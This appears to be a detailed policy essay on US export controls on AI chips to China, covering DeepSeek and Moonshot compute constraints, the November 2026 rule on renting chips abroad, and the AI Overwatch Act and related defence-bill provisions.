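Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in mid-2026 that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources", according to meeting minutes that Zhang describes in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes at the time. According to them, the company is 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders, has achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power, and has the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which arrived in the two months before the meeting.

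The controls are only part of Liang's explanation. DeepSeek had just raised more than $7 billion, and he said that even if it spent all of the money on compute, it could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, an unofficial translation, he also said that DeepSeek was behind in high-quality labelled data because American companies started earlier, and that neither more money nor more chips would let it catch up faster.

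Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions in July 2026, days after launching Kimi K3. It did so because requests had brought its chips close to capacity, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026). "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote in a post quoted by PYMNTS. A popular launch can overwhelm a developer in any country, so the pause is weaker evidence of the controls' effect than Liang's figures.

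Chinese chips have been hard to train on. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Since then, the delivery company Meituan has announced that it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible. They used a standard approximation that training takes about six operations per active parameter (parameters are the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data.

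6 × 48 billion active parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 10^25 operations

Meituan's training run for LongCat used about as much compute as the EU AI Act's threshold. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the run would have taken about 33 days on 50,000 older Ascend-class chips. They find Meituan's account feasible, although the company did not disclose how long training took. LongCat performs below the leading models.

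They also compared the newer Ascend 950DT with the GB300. One GB300 matches about three Ascends in answering requests and eight to ten in training. A training run the size of Kimi K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascends and five days on 50,000 GB300s. The final run may use only a fifth of the compute that goes into a new model, with the rest used for experiments and later training. The controls can therefore delay a Chinese developer by many months even when it has enough chips for the final run.

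Scarcity has also affected how Chinese developers design models. Chan says they make heavy use of "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the model, and of methods that store numbers with fewer bits. American companies use both, but he thinks necessity has made Chinese developers rely on them more.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looks for a wider response by counting how often programmers copied open language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to build on them. Around major US policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute. These are associations, and some of the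 change might have happened without the controls, since ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first chip limit. If the controls contributed, they encouraged the independent Chinese ecosystem that Huang warns about.

### A small gap in models

The best open-weight model of late 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Sebastian Raschka calculated this from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months. DeepSeek estimated that its own lag was longer still. These figures cover different companies and tasks, and Raschka's excludes models that American companies have not released.

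DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800s, which the first rule allowed. This case falls outside the "catch-22" that Phenomenal World says the success of Chinese models poses for the controls: either the ban on chips worked, and DeepSeek proved that good models don't need American hardware, or it failed, and DeepSeek got the hardware illegally. DeepSeek's success does not show what it could have done with no American chips, or with as many as it wanted.

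Chinese companies continued to buy the H20 legally, and some used smuggled chips or rented compute abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. It does not estimate how many of these Chinese companies use. The developers of the Chinese models therefore had more American compute than the rules suggest.

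Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, also narrows the gap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each reported large campaigns in which outsiders used networks of accounts to collect answers for this purpose, and Anthropic attributed some of these campaigns to DeepSeek and other Chinese developers. Distillation lets a company come close to a rival's model with less compute, but the company may find it harder to overtake that model. Chan regards distillation as a serious problem but doubts that it explains most of China's progress, because Chinese researchers also publish real innovations.

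Nobody can observe how China would have developed without controls, so Anthropic's comment instead cited an Epoch analysis of the compute used to train notable models. American developers had increased their training compute fivefold a year since late 2021, while Chinese developers, who had previously been catching up, had increased theirs only threefold a year. At those rates, the American lead grows more than fourfold in three years. But the Chinese slowdown began about a year before BIS limited any AI chips, so the limit cannot have started it, though it may have prolonged it.

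RAND's argument about total compute explains how the controls could matter even with a three-month gap. A country with a tenth of the chips can train a few excellent models but can't run as many copies of them or as many experiments. Moonshot's suspension of subscriptions is a small example. The controls have probably made compute scarcer and more expensive in China than it would otherwise have been, but they haven't kept Chinese developers several years behind the frontier.

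### Beijing's own export controls

China has also built its own export controls. In early October 2025, its commerce ministry announced sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons, and of other critical minerals. American manufacturers depend on Chinese supplies of these materials, much as Chinese AI developers depend on American chip designs.

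It is hard to call this simple retaliation for the chip limits, since Washington had agreed to allow H20 sales three months earlier. But in late September, BIS had extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Both governments suspended their autumn measures in November 2025 as part of a trade truce.

In July 2026, Shilov (2026), in *China is considering export controls on AI technologies*, reported that China's commerce ministry was weighing limits on exports of advanced models and training data, and on overseas acquisitions of important technology companies. The ministry was also considering barring Chinese companies from using foreign chip factories. That would cut other Chinese companies off from TSMC, as Washington had already done to Huawei. China itself would then be weakening the deterrent that Thompson wants to preserve.

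On 16 October 2026 the ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict deploying listed models overseas but let foreigners use them through websites and apps. It would also exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that it wanted to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters of the listed technologies must already register in advance, even though no final list has taken effect.

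Beijing's draft proposed a restriction similar to the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which Washington had already abandoned. Both exempted published models and use over the internet.

Volokh's mechanisms operate within one country, but one government's controls can also give another government a grievance and a model to copy. Someone who supported the 2022 chip limits but dislikes Chinese limits on minerals and AI should therefore count the Chinese limits as a possible harmful result of the chip limits. It is uncertain how much the chip limits contributed, because Beijing has its own reasons to keep valuable technology at home and could have used its hold on minerals in any serious trade dispute. The 2025 truce also shows that governments can back down together.

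### Leverage or a faster race

Many people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control want the United States and China to agree to slow down or pause before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They disagree about whether the chip controls make such an agreement more likely.

Those who favour the controls argue that China will accept a pause only if it expects to lose the race otherwise, so selling it the chips first would give up leverage before any agreement is signed. They add that the diplomatic damage dates from 2022 and that relaxing the rules now would not undo it, so the United States would lose its advantage and gain little trust in return.

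Their opponents reply that a deal needs trust as well as leverage, and that trust is much scarcer. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration restricted chips to negotiate a pause, so Chinese officials have little reason to see the limits as a bargaining tool. These opponents argue that easing a hostile measure repairs some of the harm, even if not all of it.

The opponents also doubt that China would accept a lower ceiling on its AI than the United States has. If they are right, a pause would have to set equal limits, and the leading country would give up more. Effective controls would then make a deal less attractive to Washington, however much they pressured Beijing. The opponents compare this with the cold war, when the superpowers agreed to limit nuclear arms only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

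The case for leverage depends on a government wanting to use it for this purpose, and so far none has. When Trump allowed H20 sales in 2025, China hawks suspected that he was seeking concessions in trade talks. If the controls gave him leverage, he may have used some of it in those talks.

Some people in AI safety see a slippery slope in their colleagues' advice. An analyst decides that a race between the US and China is more or less inevitable, then urges officials to run it properly, for instance by selling China fewer chips. If enough experts do this, they help bring about the race they feared. The usual defence is that an adviser can oppose the race and still tell officials set on winning it that selling chips to their rival makes no sense. That is a fair argument, but the officials may act on the chip advice and ignore the objection to racing.

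## The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

Chinese developers who were short of chips at home could not buy a GB300, but until November 2026 they could legally rent thousands of them in Malaysia or Singapore and use them over the internet. On 16 November BIS announced a rule to stop this, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send AI chips to any data centre outside the United States that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. They also need one for most AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, even if no Chinese company will use them.

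### The rental gap

BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS kept that position when it restricted AI chips in 2022. A Malaysian company could therefore import H100s without a licence and rent them to almost anyone.

Chinese companies used the gap early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company on the US trade blacklist, rented access to Nvidia's A100s through third parties. By 2026 the business was much larger. The Singapore company Megaspeed had built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology giants, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole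 that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The Wall Street Journal reported that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of compute for China's leading AI companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle*, cites that report but argues that the US government mostly chose this system, and for good reasons.

Nobody has published a reliable total for these rentals. BIS did not quantify them when it announced the rule, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted, and Epoch AI's estimate of nine million rentable H100-equivalents covers customers of every nationality. One rough clue is the $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, a figure tracked by the research firm SemiAnalysis and reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole*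 (2026). That is slightly more than Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in 2026. But the contracts may run for several years, and some of the customers may not be Chinese.

SemiAnalysis also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses this figure for chips that ended up inside the country, so it does not measure rentals. News summaries nonetheless put it beside the previous figure.

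### What counts as significant

BIS defines "significant" compute as more than 12 million TPP, added up across the chips that a data centre provides to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places. By the scores used for export licences, the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300 GPUs

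12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Two hundred GB300 GPUs fill fewer than three of Nvidia's racks. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary customer in Brazil buy more than twice as much each year without a licence.

The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for such companies "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), where SI, for "super intelligence", is the rule's term for AI. The limit is very low for that aim. At the speeds Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated, a training run the size of Kimi K3's would take more than three years on 200 GB300s. The rule therefore also restricts companies that only want to run finished models for their customers. A low limit does help enforcement by making it harder to split a training run among many small companies that rent out chips. BIS also adds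 together "linked" data centres, which share work and data over a network as a single system.

The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese video app, for example, can still rent chips to recommend videos to its users.

The rule restricts remote access indirectly, though AIAIAI.FYI describes it as treating remote access as an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS still attaches the licence to the chip. A supplier needs a licence if it knows, when it ships the chip, that the chip will go into a data centre with significant Chinese use. The same applies to a later change of use within a foreign country, so an operator that takes on a large Chinese tenant may need a licence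 for chips it has owned for years, even if it had no part in the original export. The usual "de minimis" allowance for foreign products with few American parts does not apply.

Operators that already had large Chinese tenants have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", which is vaguer than an outright prohibition. One likely reason is that an existing tenancy involves no new shipment and no change of use, so BIS may have nothing to license. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

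### Five countries and the chip factories

The other main requirement depends on where a chip is shipped. Commerce Secretary Lutnick determined that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, so suppliers now need a licence to ship AI chips there. All five would have been in the Diffusion Rule's middle group. BIS also restored the 2023 licence requirements for some 40 other countries. The legal basis for those requirements had become unclear while the Diffusion Rule was on the books but not enforced.

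Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files monthly reports. Microsoft could equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company would need one even if all its customers were Malaysian. One reason for the difference is that US officials can supervise an American parent more easily. The exemption also protects American cloud companies from local competitors.

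The list of five may grow. Stan reports that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that possible penalties include import restrictions, blacklisting and new licence requirements.

The rule also tightens a presumption about chips that factories such as TSMC make to other companies' designs. Unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer, the factory must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip for data centres. The new rule narrows the ways a factory can overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is based. TechSpot expects this to make it harder for Chinese designers to work with TSMC. This part of the rule blocks another substitute for buying Nvidia's chips, though it has little to do with renting.

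In the same document, BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, but kept that rule's worldwide authority over chips made abroad with American technology. That authority is part of the new rule's legal basis. It lets BIS apply the limit on Chinese tenants to a chip that travels from Taiwan to Norway without entering the United States.

### One data centre, before and after

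Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre in Johor with 10,000 GB300 GPUs and rents 4,000 of them to an AI developer in Shanghai. The rented GPUs total 240 million TPP (4,000 × 60,000), 20 times the limit.

Before 19 November, the company could buy the chips without a US licence and sign the lease without consulting the US government. Now it must get a licence by February, cut the developer back to 200 GPUs, or risk losing its future supply of American chips. Even if it drops the developer, it will need a licence for its next order because it is a Malaysian company in Malaysia.

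The table shows how the answer changes with the owner, the place and the tenant.

| Data centre | Tenant | New chips before the rule | New chips after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian owner, Johor | Chinese, 4,000 GB300s | No licence | Licence, because of both country and tenant |
| Malaysian owner, Johor | Malaysian bank | No licence | Licence, because of country |
| American owner, Johor | Malaysian bank | No licence | No licence, but monthly reports |
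| American owner, Johor | Chinese, 4,000 GB300s | No licence | Licence, because of tenant |
| Norwegian owner, Oslo | Chinese, 4,000 GB300s | No licence | Licence, because of tenant |
| Norwegian owner, Oslo | Chinese, 150 GB300s | No licence | No licence |
| American owner, Texas | Chinese, 4,000 GB300s | No licence | No licence |

The rule does not cover the case in the last row because a chip that stays in Texas never leaves the country. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may even build their own data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

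### Who wrote the rule

BIS normally drafts chip rules itself and sends them to other departments for comment. BIS (2026) said this one was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy at the White House. McGuire called that unprecedented. He told the Wall Street Journal, as TechSpot reported, that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end" until the White House forced it to publish. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained a few days earlier that Commerce was blocking action on Megaspeed and chip exports.

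The announcement came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive following reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content, since BIS had been asking about cloud customers since 2023, its January rule on H200 sales already covered remote users, and the House had passed a bill on remote access that month.

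As with most earlier chip controls, officials put the rule into force and then asked for comments, with a deadline of 19 January 2027.

### Suppliers go further than the rule

Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to Morales (2026) in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. Companies that sell Nvidia's chips then told neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, that they would not supply any that rented capacity to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. This condition would prevent a neocloud in Oslo from renting any GB300s to Chinese companies, although the rule allows it to rent them up to 200 without a licence.

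Nanos and colleagues collect similar reports from Southeast Asia. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four countries there, and Dell and Supermicro told customers they could not deliver servers already on order. Some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects.

These companies are cautious because a seller loses little by refusing one neocloud but could face heavy penalties if a tenant turned out to have a Chinese parent. So, at least for now, the rule blocks more business than its text requires. Suppliers cannot yet know how strictly BIS will judge licence applications, and some of the lost business may return once it starts granting licences.

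### Ways round the rule

A determined customer can still hide who owns it. The rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to check for direct or indirect control by companies in the embargoed countries, but those companies can rent servers through a shell company as easily as they can buy them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, which calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies, says controls on remote access would require identity checks like those banks carry out. However, a small data centre in Thailand may not have the regulators and records that banks work with.

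The tenant could also rent 200 GPUs at each of many unconnected sites. The slow links between sites would make that a poor way to train a large model, but it would work much better for answering users' requests, which each group of chips can handle on its own. This may be why SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train at home and run their models overseas. If they do, the rule will have made training harder without cutting off the compute they use to earn money.

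### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' access, over the internet or through a cloud service, to items covered by the export rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers, which may not include renting out a chip that stays where it is.

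Two Republican and two Democratic senators support the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill was still pending in the Senate when BIS issued its rule. The rule relies on a chip being shipped or its use abroad changing, so it is weakest for existing tenancies and has no effect on a Chinese tenant in Texas. The Act would cover both cases, so the rule does not make it redundant.

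It would also give BIS a much broader power than the November rule uses. The bill refers to foreign persons and to items under the export rules, which include software as well as chips. If Congress had passed it before June, the commerce secretary would probably have had a much stronger legal argument for stopping foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable. *AI Export Controls*, from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, accepts that the bill would restrict adversaries' military and AI development but warns that it would probably also limit AI innovation in the United States.

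### Goods or use

BIS presents the rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing restrictions. That is mostly right for the limit on renting to Chinese customers, because a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could not buy an H100 without a licence but could rent one from a local provider.

A supporter of the sales limits could still object that renting is different, because a data centre can cut off a customer within hours, while a seller cannot easily take back a chip. Rentals therefore left the United States with some leverage, and they brought Chinese money to data centres that used American chips. But a developer can download a model it trained on rented chips and keep it after the lease ends, so the objection is stronger for running models than for training them. The limit of 200 GB300s covers both uses.

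TechSpot describes the change as a move from controlling where hardware ends up to controlling who uses it. That description is fair, but the method is not entirely new. Officials had already blocked the H20 with a rule on "supercomputers", which also depends on how a buyer uses its chips. The November rule adds a burden on ordinary owners, who may now need American permission to rent their chips to a different customer long after buying them.

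The five-country requirement is harder to defend as a way to make the old restriction effective. It helps prevent diversion, but a Malaysian company with only Malaysian customers was not evading the old restriction, and it now needs a licence that its American competitor does not need.

The November 2026 rule gives the slippery-slope objection good support. Chinese companies rented chips abroad partly because earlier limits on sales kept them from buying the chips, and officials responded to this evasion with a wider rule. This is what Volokh means by an enforcement need. The dispute inside the government weakens one version of the objection, that an agency with licensing powers keeps finding new uses for them. If McGuire is right, the agency that runs the licensing system tried to stop this rule, and officials elsewhere in the government made it act.

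## Bills to bar Blackwell sales to China

The November rule limited what Chinese companies can rent abroad, but no Act of Congress yet bars Nvidia from selling them its best chips directly. Instead, the Trump administration's licensing policy keeps Blackwell chips such as the GB300 out of China. In November 2025 President Trump said the best Blackwell chips should not go to China. At the time, officials were discussing a reduced version that Nvidia might sell there. The administration turned that down too, but it could change its mind as quickly as it did over the H20.

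The AI Overwatch Act would write the policy into law for at least 18 months. On 8 December 2026, congressional negotiators published a final text of the annual defence bill that included the act, and the House could vote within days.

### The GAIN AI Act

Congress had considered a milder measure in 2025, the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. The reasoning was that factories can make only so many chips, so sales to China would leave American companies waiting for theirs.

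Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the idea into the Senate's version of the defence bill that October. He said in his office's *Sen. Banks’ Secures Key Legislation in Senate-Passed National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) that his amendments would give American companies "first access to advanced AI". Members of Congress like to attach other measures to the defence bill because it passes every year, but the House and Senate must then agree on a common text, and measures can be dropped at that stage. Nvidia lobbied to have the GAIN AI Act removed, with the White House's support, and negotiators took it out, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

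Within weeks, in January 2026, BIS revived the idea by requiring H200 sellers to certify that their sales to China would not delay American orders. But the condition applied to sales that BIS had previously blocked, so Nvidia still gained on balance.

### Which chips the AI Overwatch Act covers

Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump announced the H200 sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that House Republicans wanted Congress to oversee chip exports much as it does arms sales. The bill was thus a reaction to a looser rule, whereas the slippery-slope objection predicts that one restriction will lead to another.

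Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Mast's version of 27 June is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which uses the same chip definitions and sets out the system in full. Negotiators later changed at least the length of the Blackwell ban and may have changed other details.

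Under the June text, a data-centre chip is "covered" if it meets the performance limits that BIS set in 2023 or has a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s. The H20 falls just below the performance limits, but its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 GB/s, so the bill covers it. The Institute for Progress had asked BIS for something similar in 2025. BIS could still license a covered chip for China, but only after Congress reviewed the proposed sale.

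"Restricted" chips are a more powerful subset, and BIS would have to refuse every application to sell them to China. A chip is restricted if its TPP is 21,000 or more, the same threshold at which case-by-case review ends under BIS's January 2026 rule. The GB300's GPU has a TPP almost three times that. As in BIS's 2023 rule, a density test covers chips split into smaller ones.

The text is much stricter about new products. For data-centre chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the ban starts at the 2023 performance limits instead of 21,000, so Nvidia could not design another chip for China much faster than the H20.

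| Chip | TPP | Sale to a Chinese company under the June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,370 | Licence, after review by Congress |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Licence, after review by Congress |
| New data-centre chip as fast as the H200 | 15,832 | Banned |
| Half of a GB300 GPU | 30,000 | Banned |
| Nvidia GB300, per GPU | 60,000 | Banned |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card | about 6,700 | Outside the bill; BIS's own rules still apply |

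The same limits would apply to buyers from Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the State Department could add other countries under an arms embargo. They would also apply to those buyers' foreign subsidiaries, as BIS's existing rules do.

### How Congress would review a licence

For chips such as the H200, the June text would work as follows:

1. All existing licences to sell covered chips to China would end on the day the bill became law. ByteDance and Tencent would lose their H200 licences.
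2. BIS would refuse every new application within one business day until two weeks after the commerce secretary gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The text sets no deadline for this document, so the secretary could end the freeze quickly or prolong it.
3. BIS could then approve a sale only after sending two congressional committees the application, the proposed licence and its supporting analysis, and waiting 30 days. The wait would be 60 days for proposals sent in late summer.
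4. During the wait, Congress could block the sale by enacting a joint resolution.

Congress would require the Commerce Department's strategy to assess Jensen Huang's main argument for selling American chips to China, which is that China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy them.

BIS would also have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" help China's military, intelligence or surveillance services, even indirectly. That would be hard to certify for Tencent, which the Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. Another certificate would have to state that the sale did not harm the American lead in installed computing power. Any large sale narrows that lead, so a strict official could refuse almost any large sale.

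The joint resolution is a limited check because the president can veto it, and he will usually support a sale that his own officials have proposed. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, points out that Congress has used the same process for arms sales since 1976. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. Banks's version of April 2026 had the 30-day wait but no special power to block a sale. The wait and the certificates would therefore probably restrain officials more than the threat of a resolution.

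The Act would also loosen one control. An American company that BIS designated as "trusted" could send covered chips, including GB300s, to its own data centres in most countries without a licence. In return, the company would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, check its customers, submit to yearly audits or attestations, and limit ownership by investors from China and the other listed countries to 10%. The AI Diffusion Rule set a similar limit on computing power abroad, but the Act's limit would apply only to companies that wanted the exemption.

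### What happens after 18 months

The June text set no end date for the ban on restricted chips. It only let BIS change the thresholds, starting 24 months after Congress received the strategy, provided that the change did not harm national security. BIS would also have had to consult Congress and win a majority vote on a committee of several departments.

News coverage nonetheless described this as a two-year ban. According to a report posted in July by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the Senate's version would shorten the ban from two years to 18 months. The "two years" was probably the period in which BIS could not change the thresholds. If the December text works the same way, the ban will continue after 18 months until BIS decides to raise the thresholds. The Business Times described a ban of "at least 18 months", which fits this reading.

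Even if the ban expired automatically, Nvidia would still need a licence from BIS to ship a GB300 to China, and BIS's own rules set a presumption of denial. If the 18 months began in December 2026, they would end in June 2028, when Trump would still be president and the GB300 would be about three years old. By then, his argument for selling the H200 could apply to Blackwell too.

### How the bills got into the defence bill

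The defence bill also contains two related measures, including the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track advanced chips after sale.

The other bill, the Match Act, covers the machines that make chips. American, European and Japanese companies account for 89% of the value added in that market, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, so American controls work poorly if the allies keep selling to China. The bill would have the Commerce and State departments press allied governments to adopt similar controls. If they refused, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' machines. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that the Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Negotiators softened the bill, but McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld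 (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026) that it would still ban the use of American technology in several important tools that China can now buy.

All three bills were close to passing months before the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. In July, Senate leaders agreed to include them in a package of amendments to the defence bill. *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, written by Rocco for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the decision. But Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran, which stalled it until after the November elections.

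Huang then resigned over the scandal involving Megaspeed, a company US officials suspect of helping China get restricted chips. On 12 November the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said there was "a developing consensus in Congress" for limiting China's access, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Nvidia later rehired Huang, and senators from both parties questioned him on 3 December about whether the company had obeyed the export rules. Tim Scott, whose Senate Banking Committee held the hearing, had approved the three bills shortly before it, allowing negotiators to include them in the defence bill.

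The scandal weakened the company that had led the lobbying against the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, and it made a vote against chip controls harder to defend.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text on 8 December, and the leading House Republican on defence released it the same day. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the text would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, which the separate Remote Access Security Act also addresses. Neither chamber had passed the final text at that point.

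### The arguments over the bills

In his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Senator Jim Banks says that advanced chips are powering a race with China whose winner will decide "the future of global military superiority", and that the AI Overwatch Act reinforces Trump's policy. This is accurate for the GB300, because the June text would make Trump's policy on that chip law. But the text would also overrule him on the H200 by cancelling the licences his officials had granted.

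FDD Action (2026) repeats the argument for serving American customers first. It also quotes Lin Junyang, then a leading AI developer at Alibaba, as saying that American compute may be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours". Supporters take this as evidence that the controls work. An opponent could reply that some sales would not erase a lead of ten to a hundred times.

Democrats distrust the president's discretion more than his current policy. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September that Congress should set the rules by law, rather than leave them to talks between governments with technology executives taking part.

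The White House helped stop the GAIN AI Act in 2025 but had taken no public position on the new bills by July. When Democrats accused Trump in September of trading away the controls, a spokesman replied that his administration had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history" but did not say whether Trump wanted the bills.

Nvidia has said that the Chinese military does not buy its chips and that the H200 licences attracted little interest. It reported that H200 sales in China brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter. Such a small share makes the sales look harmless, and it also suggests that Nvidia had little to lose at the time if Congress stopped them. Nvidia's larger concern is future access to the Chinese market, since the bill would ban most new chips as well as Blackwell.

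Other companies share some of Nvidia's worries. An industry group whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google wrote to congressional leaders about the Chip Security Act in September, warning against "deepening U.S. government control over American technology". That concern is close to the slippery-slope objection. According to Roll Call, Anthropic did not join the lobbying against the bills.

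Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that the Chinese embassy said the United States should stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, and warned of damage to global supply chains. China has less reason to object to a ban on finished chips than to the Match Act, because its own officials kept most H200s off the mainland in 2026, while Chinese chip factories still depend on foreign machines.

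### Whether the time limit prevents permanent escalation

A time limit helps opponents most if the restriction ends unless Congress votes again. If the 18 months are only a minimum, opponents will need officials to end the ban. The same defence bill would also ban Chinese vehicles until at least 2042 and let the Commerce Department extend that ban on national-security grounds.

Even a firm expiry date might change little, because Congress could extend the Blackwell ban in the next defence bill, due before the 18 months are over. Experience with other temporary powers is mixed. The Patriot Act of 2001 set a four-year limit on sixteen surveillance powers. Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006 and renewed the other two several times before letting them lapse in 2020.

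In the June text, the time limit also does not apply to the licence requirement, the certificates or the review by Congress. Once officials and exporters have set these up, a later Congress could use them for a wider restriction at little extra cost, as with Volokh's street cameras. The time limit therefore reasonably addresses the fear of a permanent ban on the GB300, but does little to address the fear of permanent government control over chip sales.

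### Whether a law is harder to reverse

The Commerce Department dropped the H20 block, the AI Diffusion Rule and the licence requirement for Anthropic's models within months, without a vote in Congress. The AI Overwatch Act would rule out a similar reversal on Blackwell for at least 18 months.

Passing a law is also harder than issuing a rule, so a policy made by Congress should escalate in fewer steps. The GAIN AI Act failed, and the AI Overwatch Act reached the final defence bill only after a year and a scandal. But the same obstacles make a law hard to repeal. If a future Congress put a repeal into a defence bill, a committee chairman or the White House could get it removed, as the White House helped to do with the GAIN AI Act.

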